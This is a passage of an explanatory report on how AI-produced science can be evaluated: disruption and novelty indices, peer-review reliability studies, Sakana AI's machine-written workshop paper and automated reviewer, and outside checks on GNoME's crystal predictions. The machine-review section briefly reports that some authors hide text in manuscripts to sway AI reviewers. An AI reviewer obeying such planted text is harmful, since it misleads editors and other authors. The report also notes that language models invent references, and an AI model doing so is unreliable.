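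They also found that a fifth of the critics' data was not research. It included at least 2.8 million editorials, obituaries, letters and similar items, as well as 456 *For Dummies* guides and some of the *Captain Underpants* children's books. Items like these normally have no references. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had checked by hand, 48 were also in Web of Science, the database the 2023 study used, and it had the references for 45 of those. That is a good answer to the charge that the 2023 study relied on bad data. Papers scoring exactly 1 make up 4.3% of its data, against 23.1% of the critics'.

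But those 4.3% of papers still have a large effect on the average, because each scores 1 and nearly all the others score close to zero. They alone contribute 0.043, and Park and colleagues report an average of 0.040. If both figures describe the same set of papers, the other papers' scores roughly cancel out.

The remaining decline is also much smaller than the original one. It is 0.082, compared with the widely reported raw falls of 0.36 and 0.48, so most of the drop disappears once the model allows for missing references and changing citation habits. Park and colleagues stress that the remainder is statistically significant, but almost any difference would be in a sample of more than 20 million papers.

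They defend the shuffling test with a version of the index that leaves out c, which still declines in the real network but stays flat in the shuffled one. This is probably weaker evidence than it looks. In a shuffled network, hardly any papers cite both a paper and its sources, so b stays near zero and this index would stay flat however long the reference lists became.

Neither side has conceded. The critics have posted a further reply online. Vincent Ginis, who led the critique, said in a statement from his university, VUB in Brussels, that the correction does not show that science is becoming more groundbreaking, only that the earlier conclusion is not reliable evidence that it is becoming less so. Funk told INSEAD, the business school where Park works, that the finding "holds every time", and the school counts more than 100 studies that support it. Some of those studies use no citation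 data. Others find disruptiveness rising in young fields such as AI research, which would be unexpected if the decline were purely mechanical. But according to The Economist, which called the question moot, Petersen's group has reanalysed the data and claims that disruptiveness may have risen between 2005 and 2015.

Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, take neither side in the dispute and blame the conditions in which the two sides worked. One side could not share its data, the other had to use a different database, and each now criticises the other for the resulting mismatch. Leiden University's centre for the study of science, where Waltman works, has decided to stop using Web of Science, partly for this reason.

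The broader claim that science is slowing has other support, such as the economist Nicholas Bloom's finding that technological progress in many industries takes more research effort each year. The lengthening wait between discoveries and their Nobel Prizes may also support it. But the disruption index alone can't establish that science is slowing, because its results depend on the database and the rule for handling incomplete records.

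### Whether important papers score highly

Park and colleagues have published scores for several works whose importance nobody disputes, as well as some averages to compare them with.

| Work | Score after five years |
|---|---|
| Watson and Crick on the structure of DNA (1953) | 0.62 |
| Average of 37 landmark patents | 0.270 |
| Google's patent for ranking web pages | 0.16 |
| Average Nobel-winning paper | 0.131 |
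| Average patent | 0.123 |
| Average paper | 0.040 |
| Kohn and Sham on the structure of electrons (1965) | −0.22 |
| Baltimore on an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA (1970) | −0.55 |

Nobel-winning papers score higher as a group, but the gap of 0.09 is small on a scale two units long, and individual papers can score almost anywhere on it. Google's patent has nearly the same score as an average patent. Kohn and Sham's low score is fair by the logic of the index, because their method made an existing theorem more useful. Baltimore's low score is harder to accept, since most biologists at the time thought that genetic information flowed from DNA to RNA and not back.

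Part of the explanation may be that Howard Temin and Satoshi Mizutani reported the same enzyme in the same issue of Nature. When two groups make a discovery at the same time and one cites the other's paper, every later paper that cites both falls into group b. *Machine learning rewrites the rules for measuring scientific disruption* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a newer measure meant to handle such cases. The measure gives each paper two positions on a map of the whole citation network, one for the research it builds on and one for the research it inspires.

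Independent tests have found only modest agreement between the index and experts' choices. Bornmann, Devarakonda and colleagues (2020), in *Are disruption index indicators convergently valid?*, compared several versions of the index with labels, such as "new finding", that specialists had given to about 120,000 biomedical papers. The version that did slightly better than the rest puts a later paper in group b only if it shares at least five references with the work. This is sensible, since a single shared reference may just be to a standard laboratory method. Bornmann and Tekles ran a similar test on papers that editors of Physical Review Letters had picked as milestones, and the same version again did better than the original formula. The index therefore partly agrees with experts' choices, but the claim about decline relies on a version that agrees with them less well.

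What would this mean for someone using the index to find important work? According to Park and colleagues, an increase of 0.082 lifts a middling paper to the 93rd percentile, so about 7% of papers score at or above that level. Suppose, generously, that half of all significant papers do. If 1 paper in 100 is significant, then about 7% of the high scorers are:

(0.50 × 0.01) / (0.50 × 0.01 + 0.07 × 0.99) ≈ 0.07

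That is seven times as good as picking at random, which may help a historian decide where to look first, but it would be a poor reason to announce a breakthrough.

*Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* reports that highly cited papers also do not tend to score especially high. The index was invented to measure something other than popularity, so citation counts cannot be used to confirm its scores. Funk himself told the science writer Nicola Jones that citation measures are "kind of far from the thing that we really want to measure" (Jones, quoted in Curry 2026, *Meta Morsels 3*).

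### Unusual combinations and new words

The disruption index depends on what happens after publication. Other measures look at the paper itself, so they are available on the first day.

Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical combinations and scientific impact*, started from the view that new ideas are mostly new combinations of old ones. For every pair of journals in a paper's reference list, they compared how often the pair occurs with how often it would occur if citations were random. Across 17.9 million papers, those with mostly very conventional pairings and a few unusual ones were about twice as likely as the average paper to become highly cited. Papers with unusual pairings but no conventional core were less likely to do so than papers with both.

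Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, use a stricter definition. They count only pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and they allow for how distant the two journals are from each other, as they explain in *Bias against novelty in science* (LSE Impact Blog, 2016). Both measures identify papers that draw on unusual combinations of sources, but neither shows whether those papers are good, because anyone can cite two unrelated journals together.

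*Beyond Citations* (Arts, Melluso and Veugelers, 2023) measures novelty from the text of papers instead. A program goes through titles and abstracts in order of date, marks each word, phrase or combination of words that has never appeared before, and counts how many later papers reuse it. The paper reports that these measures separated papers linked to Nobel Prizes from literature reviews, which summarise old findings, better than citation-based measures did. Counting reuse usefully filters out misspellings and private jargon, but it requires waiting for later papers, as counting citations does.

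The text measure could overstate the novelty of the gluon formula. It would presumably count the term "half-collinear" as new, but matching words cannot detect an old suspicion, such as the one Sotnikov described, under a new name. In mathematics the measure seems more likely to understate novelty, because a proof of a famous conjecture may use only words that have been in the journals for a century.

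### Papers that wait for decades

Five years is a short time in which to judge a paper. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, searched 22 million papers, spanning more than a century, for work that went unnoticed at first and then became important. Earlier researchers had set arbitrary thresholds for how long a paper must go unnoticed, and had concluded that such cases were rare. Ke and colleagues instead drew a straight line from a paper's citation count in its year of publication to the count in its most-cited year. For each year in between, they measured how far the real count fell below the line and divided that shortfall by the year's citations (or by 1 if there were none). They then added up the results.

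A paper whose yearly citations rise by one each year, reaching ten in its tenth year, follows the line exactly and scores zero. A paper with no citations for nine years and ten in the tenth scores 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 paper on what physicists now call entanglement scores 2,258, and by this method it woke up in 1994. Scores ran smoothly from zero to the thousands, with no natural gap between sleepers and ordinary papers, so delayed recognition is a matter of degree. Many of the sleepers woke up in a different field from the one they were published in.

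Park and colleagues mention the same 1935 paper as one of the classics without references in their data. Other physicists responded to it in print within months, so under the formula it should get the top score of 1 after five years. The index would have correctly marked Einstein's paper as important nearly six decades before citations did, but because its reference list was empty.

Novel work seems to be especially slow to get noticed. Wang and colleagues found that papers that cited new combinations of journals were less likely to be among the most cited over short periods. In Social Science Space (2016), they wrote that moderately novel papers had a clear advantage only after nine years or more. Highly novel papers also appeared in journals whose Impact Factor, the average number of citations a journal's recent papers receive, was 18% lower than for comparable papers. Funders and universities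 typically count citations over two or three years, when the most original work does worst.

In a study published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in October 2026, researchers tried to extend the disruption index to measure whether a paper's disruption lasts. As 王 (2026) reports in *资深科学家的颠覆性成果“更长久”*, they first identified highly disruptive papers and then checked whether later work had displaced them. They covered more than 11 million papers by about 206,000 scientists with careers of over 40 years. The chance that a paper was both disruptive and lasting rose from about 1% at the start of a career to about 2.2% after 40 years. Senior scientists also get more citations, press coverage and grants, which may be why their papers last longer. Sam Arts, who helped invent the text measures, warned that a paper's survival in a citation network is not the same as the lasting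 influence of its ideas.

### Scoring a result that an AI produced

The gluon preprint came out in February 2026, so it cannot have a five-year score before 2031. Almost all the other recent AI results are also too new to have one. AlphaFold's main paper, one of the few prominent exceptions, reached five years in July 2026, long after the Nobel committee had decided to honor the work.

When the scores do arrive, they will partly reflect publicity. A company's announcement of an AI discovery attracts essays on the future of science, policy reports and surveys of AI. People writing these cite the result as an example but have no reason to cite the physics or chemistry papers it builds on, so all of these mentions fall in group a. Adding 40 of them to the earlier example paper, with a = 10, b = 5 and c = 20, raises its score from 0.14 to 0.60, close to Watson and Crick's, even if no specialist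 has changed the direction of their research because of it.

It is also easy to game a criterion outright, by meeting its letter without the achievement behind it. In 2024 a cat named Larry acquired an h-index of 11 on Google Scholar, which means eleven papers with at least eleven citations each. Woelert (2026) recounts in *Why Citations Are Moribund* that Reese Richardson built Larry's profile to show how easy this was, and adds that curated databases such as Web of Science have problems of their own. A disruption score is even easier to fake than an h-index, because authors need only shorten their reference lists, and referees will rarely suspect a motive for a short list. Language models have also made it easy to produce the citing papers. Turner (2026), in *What Counts as Impact?*, quotes the biologist Ran Blekhman's observation that generating a plausible paper no longer requires doing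 any research.

Machine-written reference lists could distort scores even when nobody is trying to cheat. Language models sometimes invent references. Nobody else cites a paper that doesn't exist, so an invented reference adds nothing to b or c, and a list made up entirely of inventions gives a score of 1, the same as no list at all. Models can also distort scores by citing real papers. Algaba and colleagues, the Brussels group that found the missing references, reported in 2024 that GPT-4 favours highly cited papers more strongly than human authors do. Thousands of later papers may cite one of these without citing the new work, and all of them count towards c. If c in the running example is 2,000 instead of 20, the score falls from 0.14 to 0.002. The gluon preprint may have this problem even without machine-chosen references, since it cites well-known papers in a busy subfield.

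Large studies of AI and citations have dealt mainly with scientists who use AI tools. One in Nature covered 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, according to 虎嗅网's *AI for Science最难学会的，是换一个问题* (2026). Researchers who used AI published more, received more citations and became project leaders earlier. Across the same papers, the range of topics scientists studied shrank by 4.63%, and their interaction fell by 22%. Citation counts alone would make this look like a success, because they don't measure the narrower range of topics or the reduced interaction. The study doesn't show that the tools caused the extra citations, because ambitious people in fashionable fields may adopt them sooner. It also doesn't measure discovery by machines, since it counts a chemist who uses a model to sort images along with one whose model proposed the experiment.

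Citation records are no better at separating the human contribution from the machine's. Balazs Aczel, a psychologist in Budapest, said of the October 2026 study that authorship data on a paper with several authors cannot show whose idea it was. A junior scientist with a disruptive idea may invite a famous colleague to be a co-author for strategic reasons. Both of those people would be listed on the paper, but journals generally don't accept AI systems as authors, so the record doesn't show a model's share.

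A forecaster could still write a question about the disruption score of an AI result, but would have to specify the database and its version, the number of years of citations to count, and how to treat papers with missing references. For the gluon formula, the answer would come in 2031, and a different database might give a different answer.

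## A machine-written paper and the reliability of peer review

Citations take years to build up, but peer review, in which specialists assess a paper or proposal before publication or funding, takes only months. Most scientists treat passing it as the minimum a result needs before they take it seriously. Reviewers see only a manuscript, so they can assess an AI system's work in the same way as a person's. In March 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced that a paper written entirely by its system had passed peer review.

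### Three papers among 43

The system, AI Scientist-v2, does research on machine learning, where experiments usually run on a computer. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Given a broad topic, a language model proposes ideas and discards any that look too similar to papers in an online database. It then writes and runs code for an experiment and branches out from the result, repairing some of the attempts that crashed and refining the most promising of those that worked. Finally, it writes up the results with charts and references, and a separate program reviews the paper. The first version needed people to supply starting code for each topic. Its experiments were also often short-sighted, which is why the second version searches through many branches, according to the technical report, *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025).

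Sakana AI, working with researchers in British Columbia and Oxford, sent three of the system's papers to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the three leading conferences in machine learning. The workshop, I Can't Believe It's Not Better, collected cases in which a promising method had disappointed. Its organisers agreed to the experiment and told the reviewers that some of the 43 submissions were machine-written, but not which ones.

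One of the three papers reported obstacles to a new way of training neural networks. Its reviewers gave it 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold and placed it in the top 45% of submissions. The other two papers scored below the threshold. Sakana AI and the organisers had agreed beforehand to withdraw all three papers regardless of their scores, because the field had not yet decided whether machine-written papers belong in the same venues as other papers. The organisers therefore skipped the meta-review, the final step, in which they could have overruled the reviewers. They said afterwards that they would very probably have accepted the paper. Sakana AI's announcement, *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), calls the paper a "publication", although it was never published.

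The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, against 32% at the main conference. If the three papers had been typical submissions, about two would have been accepted, with a 22% chance of one or none. The system therefore did slightly worse than an average entrant, though three papers are too few to show much. Sakana AI's own researchers also reviewed the papers and judged that none was good enough for the main conference. They found embarrassing citation errors, such as crediting a 2016 work with a type of neural network that others had invented in 1997.

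The two accounts differ a little on how much people contributed. According to the announcement, people only set the topic and picked three papers. Lu and colleagues add that people selected the most promising outputs at each stage, checking whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code worked and whether the formatting was correct. They argue that this filtering only saved money, since the system would have produced the same three papers anyway, along with others. That is true of the papers' wording, but reviewers scored only papers that people had selected, and an unselected batch would presumably have scored lower.

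Sakana AI released the technical report and the code in April 2025, and Nature published the full account in March 2026. Nature's referees assessed a description of the system, so their approval gives no further information about the paper on neural networks.

### Two committees for the same paper

Passing peer review means more if different reviewers would have reached the same verdict. NeurIPS, another of the three leading conferences, has twice tested this on its own submissions. In 2014 its chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the papers to two separate committees. Their 2021 paper, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, reports that of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on 43.

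The two committees disagreed on 26% of papers, close to what the two chairs had guessed in advance (25% and 20%). But each committee had accepted only 43 or 44 papers, so each had rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, and this alarmed people. The sample was small, and Cortes and Lawrence estimated that the true overlap between two committees' choices could be anywhere from 38% to a little over 60%.

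The chairs of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment with 882 papers, without telling the reviewers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, found that the two committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%. Committees choosing at random would have disagreed on 35%. The 23% counts 118 withdrawn papers as agreements, and without those the figure is 27%. Again, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous, but their verdicts were opposite.

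Beygelzimer and colleagues also worked out what would have happened if the conference had been more or less selective.

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | The same, if both chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those chosen for talks and "spotlights" | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| All except the borderline acceptances | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
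| As decided in 2021 | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Borderline rejections as well | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

The top row matters most for judging significance, because NeurIPS chooses talks and spotlights partly for their interest to a wide audience. One committee picked 29 such papers and the other picked 25, with 3 in common, which is only slightly better than chance. Accepting the borderline rejections would not have made the decisions more arbitrary relative to chance.

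To find the source of the disagreement, Cortes and Lawrence split each reviewer's score into three parts: the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, the reviewer's general strictness, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. After they removed strictness, the shared and personal parts were almost exactly equal, so about half of a typical score was opinion that the other reviewers did not share.

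Even this may be generous. If r is the reliability of one reviewer, meaning the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same papers, then the reliability of the average of n reviewers is

R = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If r = 0.5, the average scores from two committees of three reviewers should correlate at R = 0.75. The measured correlations were 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021, which by the same formula imply an r of about 0.3.

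### Journals and grants

Referee reliability is similar in other parts of science. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found an average reliability of 0.34 for a single referee. Larger studies tended to report lower values, so the true figure may be lower. The average Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.17. Two referees who each recommend accepting half of all manuscripts would then agree on about 58% of them, compared with 50% by chance.

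In a classic 1981 study of grants, published in Science, Jonathan Cole, Stephen Cole and Gary Simon took 150 proposals that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) had already judged, half of them successful. There were 50 each from chemical dynamics, solid-state physics and economics. The National Academy of Sciences had new reviewers score them again, and the researchers ranked the proposals in each field by the old scores and by the new ones. A quarter of the proposals were in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. With random rankings, half would be, so the researchers concluded that a proposal's fate depended about equally on its merits and on luck.

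Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, objected that no decisions had been reversed, because NSF officials never reconsidered the proposals with the new reviews in hand. The study left out the reviewers' comments, which officials read when making real decisions, and the panel they consulted in economics. The old and new average scores correlated at 0.60 to 0.66, which looks respectable, and counting reversals only made the same correlation sound dramatic. Using more reviewers would raise the correlation. Harnad also thought some disagreement is healthy, because reviewers with different knowledge notice different things.

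He was right about what the 1981 study could show. But the NeurIPS committees made real decisions, after their members had read and discussed one another's comments, and they were no more consistent. Harnad's correlations, with close to four reviewers per proposal, again imply a reliability of about 0.3 for one reviewer.

The most pessimistic result comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) asked 43 experienced reviewers to assess 25 applications under the usual NIH procedure and found no agreement. Reviewers also differed in how they turned strengths and weaknesses into a number. Elizabeth Pier said in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that each reviewer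 was very consistent, but three weaknesses could worsen the score far more with one reviewer than with another.

This study doesn't show that peer review is completely arbitrary, though other writers have cited it as proof. All 25 applications had won funding, either at once or after revision, so the reviewers were comparing only good proposals. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, explain why that pushes reliability towards zero. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between proposals. Suppose that over the full range of proposals those differences have a variance of 1 and reviewers' opinions add 2, so that reliability is 1/3. Among the best proposals, the variance from real differences might shrink to 0.1 while opinions still add 2, and reliability falls to 0.1/2.1, or about 0.05. When Erosheva and colleagues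 used applications from the full range of quality, sent to the NIH and to another reviewing body, they found reliability above 0.6.

Their correction restores the case for using peer review to sort the full range of proposals. It doesn't help with picking the best from a set of good ones, which a search for significant discoveries requires.

*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports that agreement among reviewers on the same panel rose from 0.08 before discussion to 0.67 afterwards, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement between panels after discussion was −0.05. Each panel had reached a consensus that other panels didn't share, so a unanimous panel is weaker evidence than it looks.

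The latest large study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), is somewhat more encouraging. It analysed 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian funders and found average reliabilities between 0.50 and 0.65. A common standard for good reliability is 0.75. At the single-reviewer reliabilities reported in earlier studies, a funder would need 6 to 15 reviewers per application to reach it. Only 3% of the disagreement came from reviewers who habitually differed from the others, so replacing them would achieve little. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members did.

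A few schemes do report high agreement between reviewers. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found it in the European Union's fellowship programme, and suggests that the generally high quality of the proposals partly explains it. Reviewers who give nearly every proposal a high mark will agree with one another, but their marks won't help identify the best proposals.

### Whether the scores predict influence

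Reviewers could agree perfectly and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both accept papers according to the number of references, which would be completely consistent and useless. So they looked up how often other researchers had cited the 2014 submissions seven years later. (Citations are a flawed stand-in for importance, but they are at least independent of the reviewers.)

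Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence traced, it was 0.22. The scores therefore helped somewhat in predicting which rejected papers would get few citations, but they gave no useful information about which accepted papers would matter. Part of the difference may be due to the narrow range of quality among accepted papers, which lowers this correlation just as it lowered agreement among Pier's reviewers. That explanation is limited, though, because accepted papers differed enormously in citations. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

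NeurIPS had also asked reviewers whether each paper might have a major impact. Their answers had a slightly higher correlation, 0.16. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews had the highest, 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that confidence reflects clear writing, because clear papers make reviewers feel sure of themselves and also attract readers.

Medical journals show the same pattern. Kyle Siler and his colleagues followed 1,008 manuscripts sent to three leading journals, as Physics Today reported. The editors rejected 722 without review and eventually accepted 62. The accepted manuscripts received more citations on average than the 757 rejected ones that later appeared elsewhere. Manuscripts rejected after review also received more citations on average than those rejected without it. Editors and referees therefore tended to favor papers that were later cited more. Yet the 14 most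 cited articles had all been rejected, 12 of them without review.

*The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* also provides evidence that rejection carries information. Papers that one journal had rejected later received only about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. Hasty resubmission could explain some of the gap, but its size is hard to reconcile with random rejection.

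Grant reviews also have some predictive power. Among 137,215 NIH project grants funded from 1980 to 2008, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer high-impact papers, even among applicants with similar records. But among grants with scores in the best fifth, the scores poorly predicted which would be most productive. By 2013 the NIH was funding only 14% of applications, so reviewers now have to choose among applications in this range.

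### Why flaws are easier to agree on than importance

A paper can fail because of a single flaw that any competent reader can check, such as a bug in the code, a missing control, or a result that was already published. Once one reviewer points out the flaw, the others can usually see it. But reviewers have to guess whether a paper is important, because that depends on whether others will build on it.

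*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* measured how often pairs of reviewers agreed on whether real grant applications fell above or below a hypothetical cut-off score for funding. The pairs agreed about 81% of the time on applications below the cut-off and about 34% of the time on those above it, and greater expertise made no difference. Some of that gap is arithmetic, since two people choosing a small top group will overlap less than two people choosing a large bottom one. The reviewers' scores were further apart for the weak applications, but a funder only needs them to agree that an application should fail, not on how bad it is.

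Arithmetic doesn't explain everything, though, because the NeurIPS comparison allows for chance and the top papers still came out worst. In *Consensus and the reliability of peer-review evaluations*, the sociologist Stephen Cole, one of the three researchers behind the 1981 study, argues that low agreement reflects a real lack of consensus at the research frontier of every discipline. Scientists agree about textbook knowledge, which almost by definition doesn't yet include a significant new discovery.

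Reviewers also have to combine several judgements into one number. In its 2014 reviewer instructions, NeurIPS listed quality, clarity, originality and significance, then asked for a single score from 1 to 10. One reviewer may care mostly about rigour and another about originality, so one can give a paper an 8 and the other a 4 without either misreading it. Cortes and Lawrence suggest asking for separate scores and agreeing in advance how to combine them. This would probably make the total more reliable, but it would not make reviewers better at predicting significance.

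Authors also have trouble judging their own papers. In a NeurIPS 2021 survey, co-authors who had written several papers together disagreed on which of two was better about a third of the time. Authors typically gave their own papers about a 70% chance of acceptance, but the actual rate was 26%.

### Fifty attempts

Inconsistent reviewing rewards persistence. Suppose a system writes mediocre papers, each with a 5% chance of acceptance, and its owner submits 50 different ones. If the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one gets in is

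1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

and the owner can expect two or three acceptances. The 5% is not far-fetched for competent but unremarkable work. At NeurIPS in 2021, the second committee accepted 15% of the papers that the first had rejected.

People have always been able to submit many papers and publicize only the acceptances, but writing 50 papers used to take a career. A system that writes them overnight shifts most of the work to reviewers. Announcing the one acceptance without mentioning the 49 rejections is truthful but misleading. "An AI system wrote a paper that passed peer review" is therefore a poor resolution criterion unless it also specifies the venue, the number of submissions and who may choose among the drafts. Sakana AI disclosed that it had submitted three papers and none elsewhere, which makes its claim much easier to assess than most.

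*Explaining the New Policies*, from the organisers of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, reports that ICLR received 12,000 submissions for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. At three reviews per paper, ICLR 2027 needs 180,000 reviews. In 2021, NeurIPS had roughly one reviewer for every submission, so each reviewer had only a handful of papers to read. STOC used to receive about 800 papers, and its organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more if they did nothing to curb the growth.

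STOC's organisers are worried about workload, but they also say that AI tools now let people make progress on important open problems, or even solve them, without understanding the problems or why anyone cares about them. Such authors could not answer questions about their own talks. So the 2027 conference limits each author to five submissions, posts every submission publicly under the authors' names, and requires a video in which an author explains the paper. Authors and reviewers may use language models but must say how.

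With five attempts instead of 50, the owner of the 5% system has a 23% chance of at least one acceptance. That is a large improvement, but the owner can get round the limit by recruiting more people to sign the papers. The video tests whether a person understands the result. This gives the committee some evidence about attribution but is a poor guide to importance, because a student can explain a trivial theorem very well, and a proof that nobody in the room can explain may still be important. STOC's organisers call the rules experiments and say they will mainly judge the paper itself.

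### Machines as reviewers

If machines write papers, conferences will be tempted to let machines review them. Sakana AI's system includes an Automated Reviewer, which writes five reviews of a paper using the NeurIPS guidelines, then acts as the committee chair and makes a decision. Lu and colleagues measured how well its decisions matched the real ones at ICLR, and compared this with the agreement between the two NeurIPS committees of 2021. To rule out leakage, they used papers from 2025, whose decisions the model could not have seen during training.

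| | Second human committee (NeurIPS 2021) | Automated Reviewer (ICLR 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers that it also accepts | 48% | 83% |
| Rejected papers that it accepts | 17% | 52% |
| Average of correct acceptances and correct rejections | 66% | 66% |

On the bottom row the machine matches people, and Lu and colleagues describe its performance as comparable to that of human reviewers. But the rows above show that the two make opposite mistakes. People reject about half of the papers that another committee would accept, while the machine accepts about half of the papers that the conference rejected. When good papers are rare, accepting bad ones does more damage. If 50 papers in 1,000 deserve acceptance, the human committee accepts 24 of them along with about 160 others, and the machine accepts about 41 along with nearly 500 others.

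That makes the Automated Reviewer a reasonable first filter but a bad final judge, since it would discard about half of the weak papers and few of the strong ones. The version in Nature ran on 2025 models, so newer models may do better.

Lu and colleagues also used the Automated Reviewer to grade papers by The AI Scientist, and found that the scores rose steadily as they swapped in newer language models. The trend is probably real, because newer models do write better code. But one language model was grading the work of another, and the two may share biases, such as a preference for fluent prose, which is little evidence that an idea is good. The Automated Reviewer is also lenient, since it accepts half of the papers that a conference rejects.

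Machine review also creates new ways to cheat. Some authors have hidden text in their manuscripts that human referees don't see but that is meant to sway any AI system reading them. STOC's decision to post submissions publicly should discourage this a little, because anyone can look for such text. The organisers chose to post them so that reviewers can use language models without breaking confidentiality, and they expect those models to "support, not replace" the reviewers' judgement.

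An AI reviewer that gave the same answer every time could avoid the inconsistency that NeurIPS found, but Cortes and Lawrence give a reason for caution. Reviewers will always make mistakes, and when the mistakes vary, a good paper of an unfamiliar kind has a fair chance at the next conference. Of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014, at least 427 appeared in other venues, some equally prestigious. If all of those venues had used the same model, they would all have rejected any paper that it undervalued.

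## New materials and a new drug: checks by outside laboratories

Peer review committees often disagree about the same manuscript, as the NeurIPS experiments showed. When an AI system's result is a physical thing, such as a crystal or a drug, other scientists can also examine the measurements, make the thing themselves and try to use it. On 29 November 2023 Nature published two papers on new materials. In one, Google DeepMind reported that its AI system GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals. In the other, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California reported that its robot laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Within five months, outside chemists had published detailed objections to both.

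### How GNoME counted crystals

Batteries, computer chips and solar panels all depend on inorganic crystals. Finding a new one by experiment is slow, so researchers first calculate which arrangements of atoms should hold together. The standard method, density functional theory (DFT), works out a crystal's energy from the physics of its electrons, which can take days for one crystal. GNoME is a neural network that estimates the energy much faster, so researchers only have to run DFT on the promising candidates.

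Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, describe a repeated process. Programs generated more than a billion candidates by swapping elements in known crystals. They also proposed chemical formulas alone and tried 100 random arrangements of the atoms for each promising one. GNoME predicted the candidates' energies, DFT calculations checked those that looked best, and the results became training data for the next round. The share of GNoME's picks that passed the DFT check rose from less than 6% at the start to more than 80% after six rounds.

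A crystal counts as stable if no mixture of other known crystals with the same overall proportions of elements has a lower energy. Suppose the compound A₃B has an energy of −0.4 electronvolts per atom and AB₃ has −0.6. A mixture with equal numbers of atoms from each contains as much A as B, and its average energy is −0.5. A new compound AB at −0.52 is therefore stable, while one at −0.48 could lower its energy by splitting into A₃B and AB₃. Chemists call the boundary formed by the stable compounds the convex hull.

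Whether a crystal is stable in this sense depends on which other structures are in the database. The 2.2 million structures were stable relative to the earlier databases, but only 381,000 remain on the updated hull, which also compares them with one another. By GNoME's own results, about five in six of the "new crystals" are therefore not the most stable option. Some might still exist, as diamond does although graphite has a lower energy. The new structures also displaced at least 5,000 materials that databases had listed as stable, and later discoveries will presumably displace some of GNoME's.

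In DeepMind's announcement, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, Merchant and Cubuk (2023) compared the 2.2 million crystals to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. They don't show the calculation, but they mention that computational searches had found 28,000 new materials over the previous decade. At that rate, finding 2.2 million would take about 790 years, and finding the 381,000 would take about 140.

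The best evidence for the predictions came from other laboratories. GNoME started from databases as of March 2021, and chemists elsewhere kept making crystals while it ran. Merchant and colleagues found that 736 of those crystals matched GNoME's structures. This resembles the blind test that AlphaFold passed, and it shows that the method can identify crystals that can be made. But 736 is about 0.2% of the 381,000 predictions, and chemists had their own reasons to attempt those crystals. GNoME's claim to discovery is also weakest for these crystals, because others made them without its help.

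### Ten entries out of 384,870

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), two materials chemists at Santa Barbara, proposed in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery* that a predicted material should be credible, novel and useful. They call a material credible if a laboratory could make it, and novel if it is more than a trivial extension of a known compound. They looked through 250 of the 2,047 entries in an online archive of GNoME's crystals, then drew 10 at random from the full list of 384,870 stable structures.

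All ten had essentially the same structure as a crystal already in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the standard record of known crystals. The full list also contained 18,138 compounds of promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements that exist only in minute quantities. Another 23,529 entries contained technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these compounds make up 11% of the list, and hardly any could become a practical material.

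The most common problem was disorder. Terbium and samarium ions have the same charge and nearly the same size, so in a real crystal they usually occupy the same positions at random. DFT calculations assign one specific element to each position and assume absolute zero, so they place terbium and samarium in separate positions. GNoME therefore listed TbSmSeO₂ as a new compound with its own structure. A real sample would almost certainly be a random mixture, with a structure that chemists had described by 1960.

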